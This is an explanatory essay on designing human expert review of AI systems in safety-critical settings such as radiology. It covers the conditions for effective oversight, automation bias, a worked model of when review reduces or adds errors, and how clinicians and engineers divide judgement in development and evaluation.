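# Human-in-the-loop design in safety-critical work: placing expert review where it can catch errors

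## What an expert checkpoint is and when a review is real

Human-in-the-loop design means building a person into an automated process so that the person can correct it. In safety-critical work, where a mistake can injure or kill somebody, that person is usually an expert trained in the work the system does, such as a radiologist, a pilot or a structural engineer. Hospitals, airlines and engineering firms all use this arrangement, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk uses of AI. Whether the expert catches any errors depends on details that the term "human in the loop" doesn't specify.

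Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, examine the case of radiologists who read head CT scans with help from AI software. The software searches the images for urgent findings such as bleeding inside the skull. It moves suspicious scans up the radiologist's queue, marks the region behind each flag, gives a probability and drafts a report. The radiologist reads the scan, edits the draft or leaves it unchanged, and signs the report.

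The radiologist could find many things wrong with the draft. The software may have mistaken a harmless calcification for blood, or missed a bleed because the patient moved during the scan. Both errors are visible in the images, and radiologists spend years learning to see them. The draft may also conflict with an earlier scan or with the reason the patient came in.

Other faults don't show on the screen. If the hospital buys a new scanner, software trained on older machines' images may start to miss a slightly larger share of bleeds, while each report looks much as it did before. If a scan never reaches the AI server, no flag appears, which can look just like a clean result. When the software misses a bleed, the scan stays far back in the queue, so part of the harm, the delay, has happened before the radiologist opens the file. The radiologist's signature formally covers all of these faults,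 but the radiologist can catch only some of them.

### Approving, monitoring and setting up in advance

An expert checkpoint is a point in a workflow where work cannot proceed until a qualified person has judged it. The radiologist's signature is a checkpoint because no report goes out without it. Nobody approves the reordering of the queue, so that step has no checkpoint.

Experts can also oversee a system without a checkpoint. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* list human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command approaches. Other bodies use slightly different labels, but what the person does and when matters more than the label. A person in the loop approves each action. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military uses of AI, gives the example of a pilot who identifies a target with an AI system and then explicitly authorises each stage of the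 attack.

A person on the loop watches a system that acts by itself, and steps in to stop or override it. Automated insulin delivery, another case that Gaube and colleagues discuss, is close to this. The wearer monitors glucose trends and can override a dose or switch the automation off. Asking the wearer to approve every adjustment would defeat the device's purpose.

Experts can also do their part before the system runs. A radiology committee that decides which patients' scans the software may read shapes thousands of reports without seeing any of them. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's institutions, considers real-time oversight the most consequential, because the person can still step in before an output takes effect. That seems right for an individual patient, but less so for the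 scanner problem, which nobody would notice from reviewing a single report.

Tsamados and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish between needs for human judgement that are known in advance, such as a type of action that always requires approval, and those that come up unexpectedly, when the system receives an input it is not adapted to handle. A checkpoint suits the first kind. For the second, the hard part is that a person has to notice that the situation is unusual.

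### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, so a person oversees effectively only if they can reduce it. They derive four conditions from this: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They hold that oversight is effective if and only if the person meets all four.

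Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. For software that assesses university applications, the overseer may not need a stop button; being able to disregard the assessment may be enough. A "pseudo-option", a control that only seems to work, does not count. Examples are a stop button that is broken and an overseer's decision that the workplace ignores by default. By the EDPS's account, Polish job centres came close to this between 2014 and 2019. An algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers had the authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the EDPS now recommends a formal "stop-the-line" authority, which lets an operator halt the whole system without fear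 of reprisal.

Reviewers with the power to act also need to know when to use it. This requires epistemic access, which means sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of the decision situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and which intervention would help. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, proposed unsafe or incorrect ones in a number of cases, and its providers counted on oncologists to catch them. Oncologists could refuse a recommendation, but according to the EDPS, many doctors lacked the time, the tools or the understanding of the system to challenge it with confidence.

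A person with both power and knowledge may still fail to act if they lack self-control, which Sterz and colleagues define as the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow through with it. Severe lack of sleep takes this ability away, and so does a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Their example of such a job is overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on a phone. US accident investigators also found that Uber's system did too little to keep the driver's attention on the road.

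The person also has to want to reduce the risk. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and sent out debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many passed them through without proper review because management had set targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. The EDPS treats this as a lack of fitting intentions, which is fair as long as one recognizes that management's targets shaped those intentions.

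Sterz and colleagues treat the first three conditions together as moral responsibility, so on their account effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. It follows that a reviewer who had no real power, or no way of knowing, was not morally responsible for the miss, whatever the job description says. People in that position seem to sense this too. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. These results concern how overseers feel and don't show how many crashes a real choice would prevent.

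When a review fails, it rarely lacks just one condition. The Polish advisers also had heavy workloads and too little training, so they lacked knowledge as well as power. Time pressure can remove both. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) similarly argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that organisations can keep human review in name while the reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to do it.

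Whether a reviewer meets the four conditions also depends on the particular risk. A radiologist can meet all four for a bleed that shows in the images, but the same radiologist doesn't know about the new scanner's effect on the software and has little power over it. So the question "is there a human in the loop?" has to be asked separately for each kind of error.

### What the review is for, and who else is watching

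Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In a handover, the person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence, as when the server goes down and the radiologist reads the scan unaided. In error detection, the person has to spot a bad output from a system that appears to be working and decide whether to override it. In synergy, the most ambitious aim, the person and the AI together perform better than either would alone. For that, the radiologist has to correct the wrong drafts and leave the right ones alone, because every false override, in which the reviewer changes a correct output into a wrong one, reduces the gain.

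The hospital's aim determines what it needs from its radiologists. For a handover, they need to be able to read a scan by themselves and find out quickly when the software has failed. For error detection, they need to look closely at scans where the software shows high confidence. If a hospital buys the software for the promised synergy but then cuts reading time until radiologists can do little more than accept drafts, its staffing doesn't support that aim.

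No single reviewer can catch every fault, so Gaube and colleagues spread oversight over at least three layers. The radiologist who corrects one patient's report works in the real-time layer. In the systemic layer, senior radiologists, safety staff and the machine-learning engineers who build, train, test or maintain the AI system look at many cases together. They watch alert rates, clusters of overrides and changes after a software update, and they can retrain the model, restrict its use or suspend it. The new scanner's effect might become visible at this layer. In the compliance layer, regulators and compliance officers enforce legal and contractual requirements and can withdraw the system's certification.

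More layers of oversight do not automatically make a system safer. When the team applied its framework to a hiring system, writing down everyone's role exposed a risk that responsibility would diffuse between two designated overseers. The layers also depend on each other for information. Safety staff can find a cluster of overrides only if radiologists override wrong drafts. If radiologists accept those drafts, the records will show everyone agreeing with the system.

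### Automation bias and the monitor's job

Accepting wrong drafts is a well-known habit that aviation researchers named "automation bias". In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, whose instruments are computer displays. They used the term for errors that people make when automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that the person accepts the machine's suggestion instead of looking for evidence.

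Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes two forms of these errors. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. In a simulated flight task, students with an aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to flag, while students without one missed 0.18. People make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite other instruments that contradict it. In the head-scan case, a radiologist who misses an unflagged bleed makes an omission error, and one who reports a flagged calcification as blood makes a commission error.

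Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias occurs in novices and experts alike and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. This seems to conflict with the EDPS checklist, which asks for training against this bias. The two may be compatible, since Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people get better at recognising a system's errors after practising on them. Still, a training course alone is a weak safeguard for a hospital. Part of the problem is that relying on the software is reasonable most of the time. If it is nearly always right, users' attention is usually better spent elsewhere, but they can then miss the rare error. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that this over-reliance erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

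Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already explained why automation puts people in this position. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with examples from the flight deck. A designer who sees operators as unreliable tries to eliminate them, but can automate only the tasks that he or she knows how to automate. The operator is left with the rest, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and usually includes watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

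Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can do the watching instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. A classic remedy was to make operators keep a log, but Bainbridge remarked that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are", and there is no reason to think they notice more when they sign something.

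Taking over is also hard because skills fade without use, and an operator who has only been watching has no up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators of manual plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture, but an operator who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

Bainbridge called checking a computer's decisions "an impossible task" for the human operator. Where designers can fully specify a decision, a computer makes it faster than a person, weighs more factors and applies more precise criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the firm installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no clear grounds for overruling it.

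Giving the reviewer more errors to find does not solve the problem. The EDPS says that a system which needs frequent human intervention to work properly has a deficient design and should not be used until it is fixed. But a well-built system also tends to make the reviewer's job harder. Bainbridge points out that the more rarely a system fails, the less practice its operator gets, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

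This doesn't obviously rule out effective review by a radiologist. Bainbridge's operator watches a process in which little changes, while a radiologist opens one scan after another, and each brings fresh evidence. The radiologist can compare the draft with the images without following the software's calculations. Without the images, the radiologist would see only the words "no acute haemorrhage" and, like the operator, would have no evidence on which to base an approval.

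Redoing all the work is not a general solution either. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. The experts had 20 minutes to cover 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every test but found this ineffective and frustrating. Bainbridge had suggested that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them by methods and at a pace that the person can follow, even if that sacrifices some efficiency. This shifts the question from how diligent the reviewer is to where in the workflow an expert has something to judge.

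## How much error a review step removes

Adding a review step removes some errors and creates others. The net effect depends on three rates. The machine's error rate, e, is the share of its outputs that are wrong. The catch rate, c, is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer notices and corrects. The false-override rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes into wrong ones.

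The reviewer misses a share 1 − c of the machine's errors, which leaves e(1 − c). The machine gets the other 1 − e of cases right, but the reviewer spoils a share f of them, which adds (1 − e)f. In total:

error after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Review helps only if the reviewer fixes more outputs than he or she spoils, that is, if ec is greater than (1 − e)f. Setting the two equal and solving for e gives the break-even point:

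e = f / (c + f)

If the machine's error rate is below this point, review makes the results worse.

Take an invented reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly changes 2% of correct outputs. The break-even point is 0.02 / 0.62, or about 3.2%. For every 1,000 cases, the results look like this:

| Machine's errors | Errors the reviewer misses | Correct outputs the reviewer spoils | Errors after review |
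|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (10%) | 40 | 18 | 58 (5.8%) |
| 32 (3.2%) | 13 | 19 | 32 (3.2%) |
| 10 (1%) | 4 | 20 | 24 (2.4%) |

The reviewer is equally good in every row, but in the last row there are far fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct outputs to spoil. So a review that a hospital set up for an early version of its software can become harmful after a few updates, even though nobody works differently. The break-even point also applies to each group of cases separately. Software that is wrong on 1% of scans overall might be wrong on 10% of scans blurred by movement, and the same reviewer would still be worth having for those.

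### Suspicious and cautious reviewers

The table holds c and f fixed, but reviewers can trade one for the other. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats checking as a signal-detection task, which distinguishes between how well people can tell errors from correct statements (their sensitivity) and how readily they object (their criterion). A test that scores only caught errors would give a perfect score to someone who objects to everything.

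Sensitivity is z(c) − z(f), where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, and it is about 2.3 for the invented reviewer. A reviewer with the same sensitivity who objects only when nearly certain might spoil 0.1% of correct outputs and catch about 22% of errors. If the machine errs 1% of the time, the final error is then 0.88%, slightly better than the machine alone. If it errs 10% of the time, the cautious reviewer leaves 7.9%, which is worse than the 5.8% in the table. How readily a reviewer should object therefore depends on how often the machine is wrong, and a reviewer who doesn't know that rate can't choose a threshold well. Even with a well-chosen threshold, review can reduce error only slightly when the machine is already very accurate.

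Real reviewers' catch and false-override rates can be far from 60% and 2%. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled over 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When the AI wrongly contradicted people, they kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases, but when it rightly contradicted them, they adopted its answer in only 34%. If nobody abandoned an answer that matched the AI's, these averages imply a catch rate of about 45% and a false-override rate of about 18%. The AI's error rate was 23%, below the resulting break-even point of about 29%, so review would raise the final error rate to about 26%. This is a rough calculation across very different tasks, and many participants were laypeople, but it suggests that false overrides can cause as many final errors as missed AI errors do. A hospital can't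 tell whether review reduces its errors unless it measures these rates, for instance by planting known faults among real cases.

### When one kind of error is worse

The calculation so far treats all errors as equally harmful. If a machine error that the reviewer misses does k times as much harm as a false override, the break-even point becomes f / (kc + f).

Suppose the head-scan software errs mainly by missing bleeds, while the radiologist, when wrongly overriding it, mostly reports blood that isn't there, which leads to an unnecessary second scan. If k is 10, the hypothetical reviewer's break-even point falls from 3.2% to about 0.3%, and review is clearly worthwhile at a machine error rate of 1%. Now suppose the software mostly raises false alarms, and the radiologist's wrong overrides mostly involve dismissing real bleeds. If k is one tenth, the break-even point rises to 25%, and review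 does more harm than good even when the machine is wrong 10% of the time. A hospital therefore has to know which kinds of mistakes the software and the radiologist each make, as well as how many.

### Why a second checker may add little

A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of errors and misses 40%. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. But suppose 30% of the errors are invisible to both, perhaps because the evidence isn't in the file. In every hundred errors, each reviewer then misses those 30 and 10 of the 70 visible ones. If their misses among the visible errors are independent, together they miss all 30 invisible errors and between one and two visible ones, so the second reviewer cuts the misses only from 40% to about 31%.

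The second reviewer also adds false overrides. If either reviewer can change an output alone, and each independently spoils 2% of correct outputs, together they spoil nearly 4%. When the machine is wrong 10% of the time, the final error rate in this example is 5.8% with one reviewer and 5.2% with two fully independent reviewers. If the two share the blind spot, the rate is 6.7%, so the hospital would be paying for a second expert who makes results worse.

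Program versions written by separate teams can share blind spots, which makes them less able to cover for one another than some software engineers had hoped. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 such versions through a million tests each. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had already explained why in a theoretical paper. Some inputs are harder than others, so even differently designed programs tend to fail on the same ones.

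Amoei and colleagues apply this to doctors and language models with a hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases. The doctor is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71%. In the example, both are wrong in 1.5%, about 2.1 times as often. The doctor is therefore wrong on 20% of the cases that the model gets wrong, and the doctor's overall accuracy overstates how well he or she would catch the model's errors. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if joint errors exceed 1.2 times the independent rate. Applying this threshold reliably takes a very large audit. By their calculation, a pair with independent errors would pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

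Breast screening is a real but less clean example. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which single radiologists detected 73% of cancers and two readers who discussed their findings detected 85%. If their misses were independent, the two would detect about 93%. Some of the gap may come from the discussion, since two readers can talk each other out of a correct finding. In the paper's own data, two AI models detected 83% and 80% of the cancers that two radiologists had earlier missed, compared with 90% and 87% of those that screening had caught. The cancers that radiologists had missed were therefore harder for the software too, but the software's misses only partly overlapped with theirs.

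People and AI models seem to make different enough errors that each can catch some of the other's. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared human raters and AI models on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two models from different companies. In medicine, mixed groups of people and AI models did best in a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses because their errors differed, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. These results favour using a person rather than a second model to check a model's work, at least on tasks where the person is reasonably accurate.

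The difference between two checkers can disappear once one sees the other's answer. Amoei and colleagues describe a trial in which a model gave all of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first. The sample was only 58 cases, but the gap is large. Shi and colleagues found a similar effect in human raters. Of the questions that the model got wrong, groups of three raters answered 36.7% correctly on their own, but only 20.6% after seeing the model's three best candidate answers.

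Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which a person and the AI answer separately, and a second person decides only if the two disagree. In simulations using all ten datasets, this was 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. When the AI was wrong and the first person right, the second person sided with the first only 47% of the time. The procedure was still more accurate overall because the AI was usually right.

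### What experiments on people and AI have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2024) is the largest early test of whether such combinations work. This meta-analysis collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments dated January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment had to report the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The effect sizes are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances in units of standard deviation.

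The combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). There was a loss of 0.27 on decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options. There was a gain of 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image. The gain was not clearly different from zero, but it did differ significantly from the loss on decisions. A reviewer who approves or rejects an output is doing a decision task, so the loss is the relevant result here.

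The effect also depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the combination 69%, while on bird photographs people alone scored 81% and the combination 90%. The AI's error rate was 27% on both tasks, so the whole difference comes from c and f in the formula. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

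These averages cover very different experiments, and the AI systems are now old. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the analysis found no overall gain or loss among the studies from 2022 and 2023, so those studies don't show newer systems turning the loss into a gain.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to repeat the earlier meta-analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure shrinks to −0.20 without outliers, and it rests on 171 effect sizes because most experiments never measured the AI alone. Those experiments can show that AI helps a doctor, but they can't show whether the doctor adds anything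 to the AI. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although this comparison doesn't establish cause.

Medicine has little evidence of its own. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies and concluded that clinicians working with a language model did not always outperform the model alone.

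Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, dispute the pessimistic reading. Of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis, they found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When people got explanations from the AI and also learned the correct answer, the effect leaned positive (g = 0.30). With explanations alone, it was clearly negative (g = −0.31). No study had varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain this. The objection is still serious, because a person who never finds out which overrides were right, such as a radiologist who never hears what happened to their patients, has little chance to improve c or f.

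Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed 667 people who answered questions alone and then in conversation with a language model. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, people switched from a wrong answer to a right one on 29% of questions and from right to wrong on 8.6%. They also did better than GPT-4o alone, and they improved even on questions that the AI could not solve. But when Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an experiment with one-way advice, people did worse with the AI than alone on every item that the AI got wrong. Reviewing a finished report is much closer to receiving one-way advice than to having a conversation, so the favourable result doesn't easily carry over to review.

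### What the formula leaves out

The formula has no term for time. Review delays every output, including correct ones, and for a patient with a brain bleed, the delay may do more harm than the occasional error review would have caught.

It also ignores accountability. Berger, Analytis and colleagues note that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can answer legally and ethically for a decision. A hospital might reasonably keep a reviewer for this reason even when the machine's error rate is below the break-even point, but it should know that it is accepting some extra errors in exchange. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. The hospital would then have the extra errors without real accountability.

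The most serious limitation of an overall catch rate is that it doesn't show whether reviewers catch rare catastrophic errors. If one in a hundred of the software's errors would kill a patient, a reviewer with a 60% catch rate might catch all of those errors or none of them. Vaccaro and colleagues accept in their 2024 paper that including people may be worthwhile even where the AI is more accurate on average, if people reduce the number of rare but very serious mistakes. To measure whether they do, a hospital needs many cases. When a serious harm occurs in about 1% of cases, Amoei and colleagues estimate that the hospital has to examine around 1,000 to expect ten examples.

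## What domain experts and machine-learning engineers can each judge

To find out whether its review works, a hospital needs many cases and the right answer to each. Its radiologists can supply the answers but each see only a small share of the cases, while its machine-learning engineers can search all the records but most can't read a head scan. Knowledge and access are divided in a similar way at every stage of building and using the head-scan software. By the time a radiologist opens a draft report, other people have already chosen which findings the software should detect, which scans to train it on and the confidence threshold for flagging a scan.

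The knowledge divides roughly like this:

| Stage | A clinician can judge | An engineer can judge | Neither can judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | Which bleeds need urgent treatment | Whether the records contain enough examples of them | Whether a target that the records contain is close enough to the medical need |
| Data and labels | Whether a label fits the scan | Whether the same patient appears in both the training and the test data | Whether the labels are accurate enough to learn from and test against |
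| Training objective | How much worse a missed bleed is than a false alarm | How a given penalty changes what the software flags | Whether the department can cope with the resulting flags |
| Evaluation | Whether the test includes the dangerous cases | Whether the test is large enough and gives stable results | Whether a given score is good enough for use on patients |
| Single outputs | Whether this draft fits this scan and this patient | Whether the right file reached the software and the software ran properly | Why the software made a strange mistake |
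| Monitoring in use | What has changed in the clinic, and which errors are harmful | Whether the error rate has changed by more than chance | Whether to retrain the software, restrict it or switch it off |

The division isn't strict. Some radiologists write code, and an engineer who has spent ten years in a hospital knows a good deal of medicine, but a hospital can't count on having such people.

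### Deciding what the software should find

Suppose a hospital wants software that finds urgent bleeding. An engineer needs thousands of scans labelled "bleed" or "no bleed", and the easiest way to get them is to search old radiology reports for the word "haemorrhage". A radiologist would know that reports also use the word for bleeds that are weeks old and for bleeds that were looked for and ruled out. Software trained on those labels might move a patient with an old, harmless bleed ahead of one with a fresh bleed.

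The radiologist might prefer the target "bleeds that will kill the patient unless someone treats them within the hour". The engineer would object that the records don't show which bleeds those were, because doctors treated the patients and nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. So the two have to agree on a target the records do contain, such as bleeds that led to surgery within a day, and the radiologist has to say which urgent cases it leaves out.

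The training objective has a similar problem. It is the formula that tells the training process how heavily to penalise each kind of mistake. Say that missing a bleed is k times as harmful as raising a false alarm, and that the software gives a probability p that a scan shows a bleed. Leaving the scan unflagged then has an expected harm of kp, and flagging it has an expected harm of 1 − p. Flagging is better when kp is greater than 1 − p, which means when

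p > 1 / (1 + k)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the software should flag scans with a probability above 50%. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to about 9%.

An engineer has no basis for deciding whether a missed bleed is ten or fifty times as bad as a false alarm, since that depends on what happens to patients. But a clinician who chooses ten may not realise that, among scans scoring right at the resulting 9% threshold, ten out of eleven will be false alarms. The engineer also has to check that the probabilities are accurate, so that about 9% of the scans with a score of 9% show a bleed. If they aren't, the threshold doesn't reflect the clinician's choice. Once the software is in use, a radiologist who doesn't know about the threshold can't question it, much as pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX couldn't question MCAS, a flight-control function that Boeing had left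 out of their manuals.

### Labels and the people who supply them

Each training scan needs a label, which is the answer the software should learn to give. A label is usually one or two people's reading of the scan and can be wrong, though engineers often call expert labels "ground truth". Wrong labels affect both training and testing, and they can make the software look better or worse than it is.

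Suppose the software and the labels are each wrong on 5% of scans, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a yes-or-no question, the software disagrees with the label whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, of cases. The software's measured error rate is therefore almost twice its true rate.

Now suppose the software learned from labels by the same radiologists and picked up their habit of overlooking faint bleeds. It is wrong on 8% of scans, including the 5% of scans where it repeats the label's mistake. The test counts those repeated mistakes as correct, so the measured error rate is only 3%.

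An engineer who has only the labels and the software's answers can't tell which of these situations the hospital is in. A radiologist can reread a sample of the scans, but may overlook the same faint bleeds as the colleagues who labelled the scans. Better evidence comes from outside the original scans, such as a follow-up scan or a surgeon's findings. The engineer can link those records to the original scans, and the radiologist can judge whether a bleed on the later scan was already there on the earlier one.

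It also matters who the experts are. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 publications on machine-learning systems that involved experts and found that many left expertise undefined. They searched only paper titles, so they may have missed projects that used experts without saying so in the title. They cite earlier work that called a reference dataset's labels "expert" without specifying who had made them, and evidence that different expert communities labelled the same hate-speech dataset in significantly different ways. When radiologists disagree about a faint shadow, a majority vote gives the engineer a single label but loses the information that the scan is hard to read.

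Díaz and Smith also found that projects tended to use experts for textbook knowledge, for example by having them label data, and rarely sought knowledge outside formal education and professional certificates. A hospital clerk may know that weekend scans often arrive under the wrong patient number, but a project that only wants scans labelled would not consult the clerk. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022), whose work Díaz and Smith summarise, found that AI developers failed to recognise workers' domain expertise and saw them simply as data collectors, even though the workers had insights into how to collect the data and formulate the problem. If a radiologist's only task is to mark scans "bleed" or "no bleed", the developers may never learn that they have chosen the wrong target.

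### A development team and its experts

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes how three developers at a private US university worked with teaching consultants on a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. One of the researchers joined the team for 12 weeks in the summer of 2025, attended its daily meetings and interviewed both developers and consultants. The team wanted more than labels from the consultants, so it asked them to supply examples, write criteria and grade outputs. A hospital would ask its doctors to do much the same. But bad advice from this chatbot could waste a lecture and would be unlikely to injure anyone, so the study can't show how many dangerous errors such a process lets through.

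The developers first hoped to record real consultations, but learned that recording could change the conversations and put lecturers off. Instead, they built a simulator that played a lecturer with a teaching problem. Eighteen experts typed replies to it, producing over 130 dialogues. These were too few to train the chatbot, so the developers used AI to generate 1,000 more in the same style. They didn't have time to evaluate the artificial dialogues directly, so they assessed only the chatbot trained on them. A hospital chatbot developed this way would be trained on invented cases that no doctor had read.

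The experts found the simulator tiring. One worked for 15 to 20 minutes at a time and managed only two or three conversations, because the same problems kept coming up. To stay engaged, this expert looked for the more interesting ones. If radiologists chose scans to label in this way, the software would learn from a higher share of unusual cases than radiologists normally see. Experts also disliked all the typing and suggested speaking instead.

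The developers used online advice about good teaching consultations to draft criteria for judging the chatbot's answers, but realised that these were too generic. One developer guessed that their own criteria would get them to six out of ten, and that experts could raise this to nine. So they held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts, who edited the draft in a shared document. The experts then compared the chatbot's answers with scores from a second language model that applied the criteria ("LLM-as-a-judge"), and finally tried the chatbot themselves.

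The experts knew how to judge teaching advice, but their limited knowledge of AI made it harder to judge the criteria one model would use to evaluate another model's advice. "It took me a minute to figure out what we were actually doing," one of them recalled. Several kept returning to what they wanted from the chatbot. According to Szymanski and colleagues, the experts began to fully understand the judging model's role only when they saw sample scores with its explanations.

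The experts lacked feedback as well as knowledge. They noticed where the judge's scores differed from their own and tried to fix this by rewording the criteria. But they couldn't rerun the judge during the workshop to see whether the new wording changed the scores, so they made only minor edits. One expert suggested rerunning the judge live, which would have been a better use of the developers' skills than another explanation of language models, because the experts could then have judged the criteria by their effects.

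The team also asked experts to grade the chatbot's answers. For each conversation, the experts had to read the whole exchange, decide which criteria applied, give a rating and justify it. This quickly proved too tedious, so the developers took over. They felt the workshops had given them a reasonable sense of how an expert would apply the criteria. They could probably catch obvious mistakes, but they were likely to pass answers that look fine to everyone except an expert, which are the ones where expert review is most useful.

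The developers also influenced which criteria counted. The technical lead reasoned that if most answers got a perfect score on a criterion, perhaps it wasn't important, and the team tried another that might separate the models better. This makes sense for comparing two chatbots but could be dangerous in medicine. Telling a patient with signs of a stroke to call an ambulance would still be one of the most important criteria even if nearly every health chatbot did it. A clinician therefore has to decide whether to drop a criterion, even when an engineer can see that it doesn't separate two models.

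### Rubrics as a place for expert judgment

Doctors don't have time to grade every answer that a health chatbot gives. They can instead decide once what a good answer must contain and write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for scoring answers. Other people or an AI judge can then apply the rubric to thousands of answers. This works only if the criteria are right and the graders apply them as the doctors would.

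Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built RubricsTree, a rubric for personal health agents, which are chatbots that advise people using data from watches and other sensors. A panel led by a physician reviewed 4,000 real user questions and settled on more than 100 criteria, each with a yes-or-no answer. The criteria form a tree, with broad skills at the top and specific checks at the bottom. For each question, a language model selects the relevant checks, and an AI judge applies them. A specific check such as "does the answer mention the user's high blood pressure?" is meant to leave the judge less room for error than a broad one such as "is the answer harmful?"

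Zhang and colleagues compared the results with the ratings of six separate experts, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. RubricsTree scored 0.787, and an older automated method that rated answers on general principles scored 0.431. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't establish agreement with physicians, since only one of the six experts was an experienced physician. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and have begun to collect ratings from more physicians. Agreement was perfect (1.0) on questions about users' health data but only 0.657 on medical explanations.

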